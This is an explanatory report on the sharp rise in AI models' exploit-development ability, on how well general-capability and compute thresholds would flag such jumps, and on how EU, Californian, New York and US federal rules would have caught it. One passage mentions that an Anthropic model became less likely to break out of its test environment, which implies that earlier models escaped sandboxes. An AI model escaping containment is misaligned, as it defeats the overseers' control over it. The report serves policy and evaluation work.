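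Outsiders could not check most of that research in April, because more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed and the company was keeping the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so it can later prove that it had them at the time. For now, the benchmarks are stronger evidence. Anthropic ran its own models on *ExploitBench*, but the benchmark's developers verified the results.

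### A weaker case for vulnerability discovery

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. At first glance, public records seem to support this. Epoch AI counted the flaws rated high or critical in software from 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

But Project Glasswing gave organisations a new model and a large budget at the same time. An equally expensive search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

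Anthropic's most striking discoveries also lack a comparison with an earlier model. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost nearly $20,000. Without a thousand runs of Opus 4.6 on the same code, it is hard to know how much of the result is due to the new model and how much to the number of runs.

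The OSS-Fuzz test is the closest to a fair comparison because every model gets one run per entry point, though a run may cost more with some models than with others. The two- to fourfold rise in crashes suggests that Mythos Preview was better at discovery, but this improvement was much smaller than the one at the top of the ladder.

Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It found one real flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find, in which case even a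 much better model would have found little.

Glasswing partners gave favourable reports of Mythos Preview, but it is hard to use them to compare the model with earlier ones. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was describing several leading models, including OpenAI's.

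Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in judging the flaws it found. Anthropic asked security contractors to check 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Cloudflare, another partner, noticed few false alarms. Exploit development probably helps, because a working attack is good evidence that a flaw is real.

### Was the jump narrow?

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to develop exploits. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. The training data are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check this. If the explanation is right, Mythos Preview should have been unusually good at other things too.

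By Anthropic's measure, progress in general capability had sped up. The company keeps its own version of Epoch AI's general index, and this version relies heavily on internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier record-setting models and another to the scores of the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 would mean that scores rose twice as fast after the break as before it. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

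That range is wide because the later line rests on very few models. Few benchmarks were also difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic warns that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change its score. The ratio also did not predict later progress well. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the jump as a "one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line without making later progress faster.

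Mythos Preview therefore looks more like Model D in the first section's table, which was ahead in everything, than like Model E, a modest system with one outstanding skill. A general-capability threshold would have had a reasonable chance of catching it. But two later models show that models with almost the same general score can differ greatly in exploit development.

Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index (160.7 to 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error), but Mythos 5 was better at developing exploits, which is a more dangerous skill than finding flaws. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced 221 full exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. On a smaller version of the OSS-Fuzz test, both models found a flaw in about 80% of runs, but Mythos 5 reached the top tier 13 times and Opus 5 only 4 times.

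Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific cyber training, and it described Mythos Preview in similar terms. The cause of the gap is unclear. Mythos 5 may have had some training that Opus 5 lacked, or exploit development may depend on general skills that have little weight in the index.

A sceptic could also argue that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, and that better exploits were one of many results of using more computation. This would favour compute thresholds, since the most dangerous model would also be among the easiest to identify. Anthropic attributes the rise in its general index to specific advances by its human researchers, but does not disclose the details. Size could still have played a part, because one of those advances could have been a better way to train large models.

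Even if size explains the whole improvement, Anthropic could not have predicted from the model's size that Firefox exploits would go from almost never working to working most of the time.

### What later models scored

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview at exploit development. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, got a nearly perfect score on the Firefox test. The table has no Firefox results for OpenAI's models because the test is Anthropic's own.

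| Model | Full Firefox exploits, out of 250 attempts | Success rate on *ExploitGym* |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 in several hundred (earlier version) | 1.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 181 | 17.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 28.4% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 22.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 42.4% |

Some of the apparent progress on *ExploitGym* may come from extra time. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had two hours per flaw, while OpenAI removed the time limit for its two models, and Anthropic later added six-hour runs. The highest achievable score is also below 100%, because some flaws don't allow a full exploit. If about 65% do, Astra has already exploited roughly two-thirds of those.

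On *ExploitBench*, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of the 16 capabilities without prompts and 12.61 with them. It achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs. Astra then scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026, because the older flaws might have been in the models' training data. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time under the usual limit of 300 turns and 11.5% with looser limits. The new test counts only complete attacks, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from the original benchmark. The gap between the two models is still large, even though both look very strong on the older flaws.

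CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete cyber operations, also has scores for both companies' models. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra.

In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, though with added safeguards against misuse. The model roughly matched Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench.

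Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Organisations can apply to use it for security work, while the public gets the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

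## How much does a general capability score reveal about one domain?

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had almost the same general score but differed widely in exploit development. If such gaps are unusual, a general capability threshold can substitute for a cyber test most of the time. How well it works depends on how closely different skills rise together and on how an index combines many test results into one score.

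### From test scores to one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise as models become more capable, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

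WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply near that difficulty, while WeirdML separates them over a wider range.

Epoch AI uses software to estimate all these values together, choosing the combination that best reproduces the models' actual scores. This lets it compare two models that took different tests, provided enough other models link those tests. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and it publishes a 90% interval around each estimate.

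According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's score can shift slightly when results for other models are added, because the software fits all the results together. Legislators who used such an index in a law would have to specify which version applies, or a model near the threshold could cross it without having changed.

A large gain in one field only slightly raises an equally weighted average across many. Suppose an index averages ten fields, and a model scores 150 in each. Its successor gains 30 points in exploit development and none elsewhere, so the index rises by 3 points. If models normally gain 10 points a year in every field, the successor has made three years' progress in exploit development, but the index has risen by less than four months' worth.

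The formula shrinks the leap further, because no benchmark score can exceed 100%. In an example where each field has one benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the first model scores 50% on all ten. Its successor scores 95% on one and 50% on the other nine, for an average of 54.5%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimates values by minimising the squared errors. That method gives the successor a score of 151.8, only 1.8 points higher than the first model.

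Cybersecurity makes up less than one-tenth of the general score, since Epoch AI says its general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch adds 34 of them to calculate the Cyber-ECI. A gain confined to hacking would therefore barely change the general score.

### How closely skills rise together

A general score can still serve as a warning about a field it does not measure, as long as models that do well elsewhere usually do well there too. Two studies from 2024 found strong links of this kind.

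*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 open models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum, close to an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

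Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the same technique to test whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. Some of these benchmarks test hazardous knowledge, which could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Among chat models, the correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge was 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. (The published figures are negative because the study gives lower scores to models that know more.) For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of about 0.8 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

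Training compute did just as well, with correlations of 0.91 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.83 for chemistry. These results are the best evidence that a broad threshold can find the models with the most dangerous knowledge. However, completing an exploit takes much more than knowing facts about computer security, and the study did not test whether models could do it.

A much larger study, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has since found even closer links. It analysed 4,272 models' answers to multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects. The rank correlation with general ability was 0.997 for college biology and 0.981 for both virology and computer security, where 1 means that the two scores put the models in exactly the same order. College mathematics was the main exception, at 0.442.

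The 0.98 figure is probably too high to use for setting thresholds. About 98% of the models were community-made variants, mostly of a small set of related models, and half of those with a known size had around 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The statistical method also pulls each subject's scores towards the general score, so part of the agreement comes from the method itself.

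The same method gave no weight to about a fifth of the questions, including many in virology and some other subjects. They were mostly very hard. Models answered only 17% of them correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some may be faulty. But if others test real expertise, ignoring them could hide a model's unusual strength in one domain.

Epoch AI's figures cover a wider range of tasks and are lower. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields, so sharing a field makes a modest difference. The correlation between a single benchmark and the general index has a median of 0.90 and ranges from 0.46 to 0.96.

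The evidence on practical laboratory knowledge supports the same conclusion but is less precise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots models' overall capability against their errors in troubleshooting biological experiments. Stronger models tended to make fewer errors. However, the overall score included other biology tests, which makes the link look stronger than it would with a purely general score.

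### What the general score leaves out

The general factor remains large in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds almost the same figure, 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. Both studies took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate data sources would be.

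Zhu also tested whether the remaining variation was useful. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first with a single general factor and then with three factors. With the statistical methods that fitted best, three factors reduced the squared error on tests of professional and agentic work by an amount equal to about 4% of the variation in scores. The gain was small and reversed with a different family of methods, but it suggests that a single number discards some real information.

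Some of the variation that a general score misses reflects what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind the index and found a general component that captured about half the variation, and a weaker second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at long computer tasks and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

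Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that this pattern held for most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. The mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

The large general factor has two possible explanations, with different consequences for thresholds. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, skills are largely separate but rise together because developers with big budgets work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same under both explanations.

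If the deep explanation is right, a large leap in hacking alone should be rare. Under the contingent explanation, skills have improved together only because of how companies have spent their money, so a company that spent it differently could improve one skill without the others. Epoch AI considers the Claude profile weak evidence for the contingent explanation and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training might also improve performance on other tasks.

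Specialised training can leave general scores almost unchanged. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model adapted for cybersecurity. It scored 82.3% on school mathematics problems, against 82.2% for the comparison model, and 79.9% on short programming tasks, against 82.3%. A reader could not tell from these two scores alone that it was a security model.

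In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect across more than 4,000 open models. They separated general ability from the skill specific to each benchmark. General ability rose reliably with model size, but the skill specific to following instructions did not. That skill depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model after its main training.

### How many dangerous models a general trigger misses

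Even when two scores have a correlation of 0.9, one may not be able to replace the other, as an invented population of models shows.

Suppose general ability and ability in a dangerous domain are both normally distributed across models, with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that a model is dangerous if its ability in the domain is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean, which is true of about 2.3% of models. A regulator sees only the general scores and examines every model that scores more than 2 standard deviations above the mean.

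This trigger misses 94 of the 228 dangerous models, or 41%. It also flags 94 models that are not dangerous.

A model with a domain score of *x* has an expected general score of only 0.9*x*, and actual scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. A model exactly at the danger line of 2 therefore has an expected general score of 1.8, and 68% of such models fall below the trigger. At a domain score of 3, only 5% do. Most dangerous models are just over the line, where the trigger misses the largest share, so it misses 41% of all models with domain scores above 2.

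Lowering the general trigger to 1 reduces the misses to about 1%, or two or three of the 228. But the regulator must then examine 16% of all models instead of 2.3%, and only about one in seven of the models examined is dangerous. This may be worthwhile if the examination starts with an inexpensive domain test.

The next case adds a domain-only shock, in which a new training method raises the dangerous skill by one standard deviation without changing general ability. The table shows the results if one model in 20 benefits and if every model does.

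| Domain-only gain | Share of models that are dangerous | Missed with a general trigger at 2 | Missed with a general trigger at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 41% | 1% |
| One model in 20 gains one standard deviation | 3.0% | 53% | 8% |
| Every model gains one standard deviation | 15.9% | 86% | 27% |

The lower trigger worked before the shock because it left a margin of one standard deviation below the danger line, and the shock uses up that margin. Even when only one model in 20 benefits, the miss rate rises about sevenfold, and nearly all the additional misses are models with the new skill. If every model benefits, the regulator could lower the trigger again, to the mean, and miss only 0.4% of dangerous models, but it would then have to examine half of all models.

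The results also depend heavily on the correlation. With a correlation of 0.7 and no shock, the trigger at 2 misses 68% of dangerous models and the trigger at 1 misses 19%.

### Why real models are harder to sort

In the invented population, models are independent random draws. Real developers build on their earlier models, copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that this dependence can inflate correlations, since early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything.

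In Zhu's data, release dates account for about half the variation in the general factor, and removing their influence reduces that factor's share from 74.5% to about 60%. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own correlations. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 model, but different benchmarks may rank models released in the same year in different orders.

A regulator mostly has to sort models released at about the same time. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models, and the general scores within one such group are half as spread out as they are across all models. The domain scores still vary as much around the values predicted from the general scores, so the correlation within the group drops to 0.72. The group's miss rates are closer to those for a correlation of 0.7 than to those for 0.9.

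The link may also have weakened over time. In Krakauer's results, the general component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. This is weak evidence because the later period contains just four models.

Chance also poorly explains the gaps between general and domain scores. Developers train for the skills their customers want, and companies already offer models for security work, whereas a model in the invented population is as likely to be unusually bad at the dangerous skill as unusually good. A deliberate effort can produce a gap much larger than would be likely under the normal distribution, and competitors may soon copy it.

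The index is also least precise for the most capable models, because few benchmarks are hard enough to separate them. On ARC-AGI, a rise in capability from 145 to 150 adds 24 percentage points to the expected score, while a rise from 165 to 170 adds only one.

Harder tests help, but their difficulty can be uncertain. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. Rankings at the top can also depend on the details of the method. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on an open leaderboard by general ability alone, about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed in that group, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place there.

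This imprecision delays the warning. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of general progress, their method usually needed two to three months of new results to detect it. In simulations with no change, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to decide what to investigate further. A leap in one field would be even harder to detect this way because it moves the general score so little.

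### When a general score is still a good early warning

A general score is most informative about a dangerous skill when that skill grows out of broad improvements. Hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry seems to develop this way, at least in the models Ren and colleagues tested. Exploit development may too, if Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's skill came from general improvements.

A general-capability threshold has to be low enough to allow for the largest gain in a single domain that anyone considers plausible, and the index needs tests hard enough to separate the best models. A high score is then a good reason to test a model in every dangerous domain. But even with a well-designed threshold and index, a low score is much weaker evidence about a model trained specifically for one of those domains, so a rule that exempts all low-scoring models needs some other way to find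 the specialized ones.

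## Which models do compute-based laws cover, and what must developers test?

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute over general capability scores, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts. The European Union, California and New York all set thresholds in FLOP. A US federal order of June 2026 uses cyber ability instead. A compute threshold can still help catch a jump in hacking skill if every model above it has to take a demanding cyber test.

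### The EU AI Act

The strictest rules for models in the EU's AI Act apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is therefore general capability, and compute is a proxy for it. The European Commission can change the compute threshold as technology advances.

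A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished, when nobody knows how well it will hack. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

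The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. In principle, the Commission could use this power to cover a small model that had suddenly become good at exploit development. California's law doesn't give regulators a similar power.

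That could be difficult in practice. The power covers only general-purpose models, so a system that can only attack software might fall outside it. The Act also does not make clear whether a model that matches the best models in one skill, but is mediocre at everything else, has the required capabilities. Somebody would also have to notice the model first, because its developer would have no clear numerical threshold to compare it with.

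Article 55 requires developers of the covered models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, names cybersecurity as a skill to test, though Article 55 does not. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

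Signatories to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; harmful manipulation of people; and cyber offence. The Code's description of cyber offence includes automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, so a signatory can't satisfy the Code by testing only whether a model finds vulnerabilities.

Developers must complete the full assessment before placing the model on the EU market. Signatories also run lighter tests during development, at trigger points they choose, such as an amount of training compute, a date, a stage of development or a decision to give more people access. Testers must try to draw out as much ability as a plausible attacker could, and some testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected abilities. Anthropic discovered how good Mythos Preview was through roughly this kind of testing.

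By the time the model reaches the market, the developer normally sends a report on its risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Signatories also promise not to proceed if a risk is unacceptable, but each developer defines "unacceptable" in its own safety framework.

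These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties were already in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

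### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, most duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with little revenue would have much lighter duties, even if it trained an enormous model.

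The law covers "catastrophic risk". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, this means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, the model's role can be limited to giving someone expert-level help, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

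This could leave out much of the danger from exploit development. Suppose a criminal has a model write a browser exploit, checks that it works and then directs the attack. Even if the damage exceeds $1 billion, the attack may not count, because a human supervised it throughout. A developer could reasonably read the law as requiring an assessment of whether its model can run an attack alone, but not of how much the model helps a competent hacker.

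SB 53 also lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework that, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), defines thresholds for judging whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. A strict company might test exploit development on dozens of hard, recent software flaws, while a lax one might use a saturated benchmark, on which models already score near the maximum.

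When a large developer releases a new model, the law requires it to publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. According to a floor analysis for the California Legislature, the report should also state whether the model reached any of the developer's thresholds. Giving the model to outside organisations to use counts as a release, so a developer can't avoid the report by limiting access to selected customers.

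A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models that only its own staff use. It does this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the law's best chance of revealing a jump before release, but a company can go from first internal use to a limited release in six weeks, well within a three-month reporting interval. The summaries are also exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders can't see whether they mention a new skill.

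Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened. A test showing that a model has suddenly gained the ability to write browser exploits does not count as such an incident.

California can't block a release because of a bad test result. Its main sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general can seek if, for example, a large developer fails to follow its own framework. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a duty to implement the framework as well as publish it. This gives the company's promises some legal force, but it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

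An early dispute over this problem arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

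New York's RAISE Act will add little to what California's law already requires. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and imposes similar duties to publish a framework and report on models. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amendments dropped the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

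### The federal order and its classified benchmark

The federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, contains no compute figure.

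Instead, section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

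On paper, this is better suited to catching a sudden jump in one domain than any of the compute rules, because a model could qualify on its hacking skill alone, however little compute it used. The agencies also have to maintain the benchmark, which matters because hacking tests can become outdated within months. Keeping the tasks secret also makes it harder for developers to train on them.

But participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

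The criteria seem narrower than the order suggests. The White House finished the framework by early August but did not publish it, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework who say a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" clearly.

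If "state-of-the-art" refers to general ability, the federal framework would miss much the same models as a general capability threshold, including Model E from the first section, a modest system trained heavily on security work. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The framework also excludes open-weight models, which is a strange choice for a scheme about hacking, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once attackers have downloaded it.

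The timing is also uncertain. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result than testing an early one, since later training can add a lot of skill. But by then, the company's staff may have been using the model for weeks. The framework partly addresses this by limiting employees' access during the review and requiring detailed logs of who uses the model.

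The administration has reviewed at least one major model. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). It is unclear how many other models have been reviewed. In August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not name the companies involved or show that the programme was fully running, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

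Voluntary testing, which is separate from these laws, has a longer record. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has voluntary agreements with leading developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not basic facts such as how many models it has tested. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not have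 to accept AI outputs on faith in institutions alone, without evidence they can verify.

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the AI industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the announcement to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

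The table compares the four instruments on the conditions for catching a jump.

| Instrument | What brings a model in | Does it require a test of exploit development? | When do officials get the results? | What must follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | The Code requires an assessment of cyber offence, including exploits | Normally by release in the EU | The developer must reduce the risk; since August 2026 the Commission can restrict the model |
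| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | No, the developer chooses its tests | At release, or in periodic summaries for internal use | The developer must follow its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | No, the developer chooses its tests | Similar to California | The developer must follow its own framework |
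| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber ability | The government tests cyber ability; the tasks are secret | Up to 30 days before release to partners, if the developer agrees | Nothing mandatory |

### What regulators knew about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced it and gave it to outside partners 42 days later, on 7 April. To catch the jump in time, a rule would have had to get the test results to someone with a duty to act before then.

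Two of the four instruments could not have done so, because New York's law was not in force and the federal order did not exist. The order was partly a response to the model. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's April announcement alarmed officials in Washington and helped change the White House's mind about safety measures. Even if the order had been in force, a full 30-day review would have started on 8 March, 12 days after staff began using the model, unless Anthropic had approached the government sooner.

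California's law was in force and very probably applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was several billion dollars, far above the $500 million threshold. Whether the model passed the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is less certain, because Anthropic does not publish the figure. It is reasonable to infer that it did, since Mythos Preview was the most capable model the company had built and the largest training runs at the time had passed that level.

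If SB 53 applied, Anthropic had to publish a report by 7 April, because giving the model to its Glasswing partners counted as a release. The System Card it published that day contains far more about exploits than SB 53 requires. The card was in effect both the company's announcement and its legal report, so a Californian official who relied on it would have learned of the jump when the public did.

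The summaries on internal use could have given California earlier notice, depending partly on when they were due. If Anthropic had filed one in mid-February and kept to a three-month schedule, the next would have been due in mid-May, more than five weeks after the announcement. If one had been due at the end of March, it could have arrived a week before the announcement. The summaries are confidential, so there is no public evidence of whether they gave earlier notice.

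Mythos Preview was almost certainly above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since dozens of models had passed it by 2025, but the Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. Supplying the model to a single organisation in the EU as part of Anthropic's business could be enough, even free of charge. If Anthropic kept it out of the EU altogether, most of the duties probably did not apply. If it was on the market, Anthropic owed the Commission a notification and, as a signatory of the Code, a report that covered cyber offence, both of which are also confidential.

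Anthropic's publicly known contacts with governments about the model were voluntary. The company said in April that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. It also had an agreement with NIST that, according to the Congressional Research Service, provides for access to major new models before and after their public release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, though no law required Anthropic to allow this. Some governments may therefore have known about the jump before the public did, but there is no public sign that any regulator first learned of it through a legally required disclosure.

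The most forceful government action came two months later and did not involve a compute threshold. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models, and Anthropic took them offline, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identifies the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It has since lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.6 went on general release in July. The government could act quickly once it was worried about a model, but it had no routine way of deciding which models were a concern.

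### Is compute still a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an early, inexpensive filter that spares small developers and directs closer testing to the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods have repeatedly allowed small models to outperform older ones many times their size. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for instance by giving it tools or more processing time per answer, which adds little or nothing to the compute that the law counts. Hooker concludes that current thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk, and suggests combining compute with other measures and adjusting the threshold over time.

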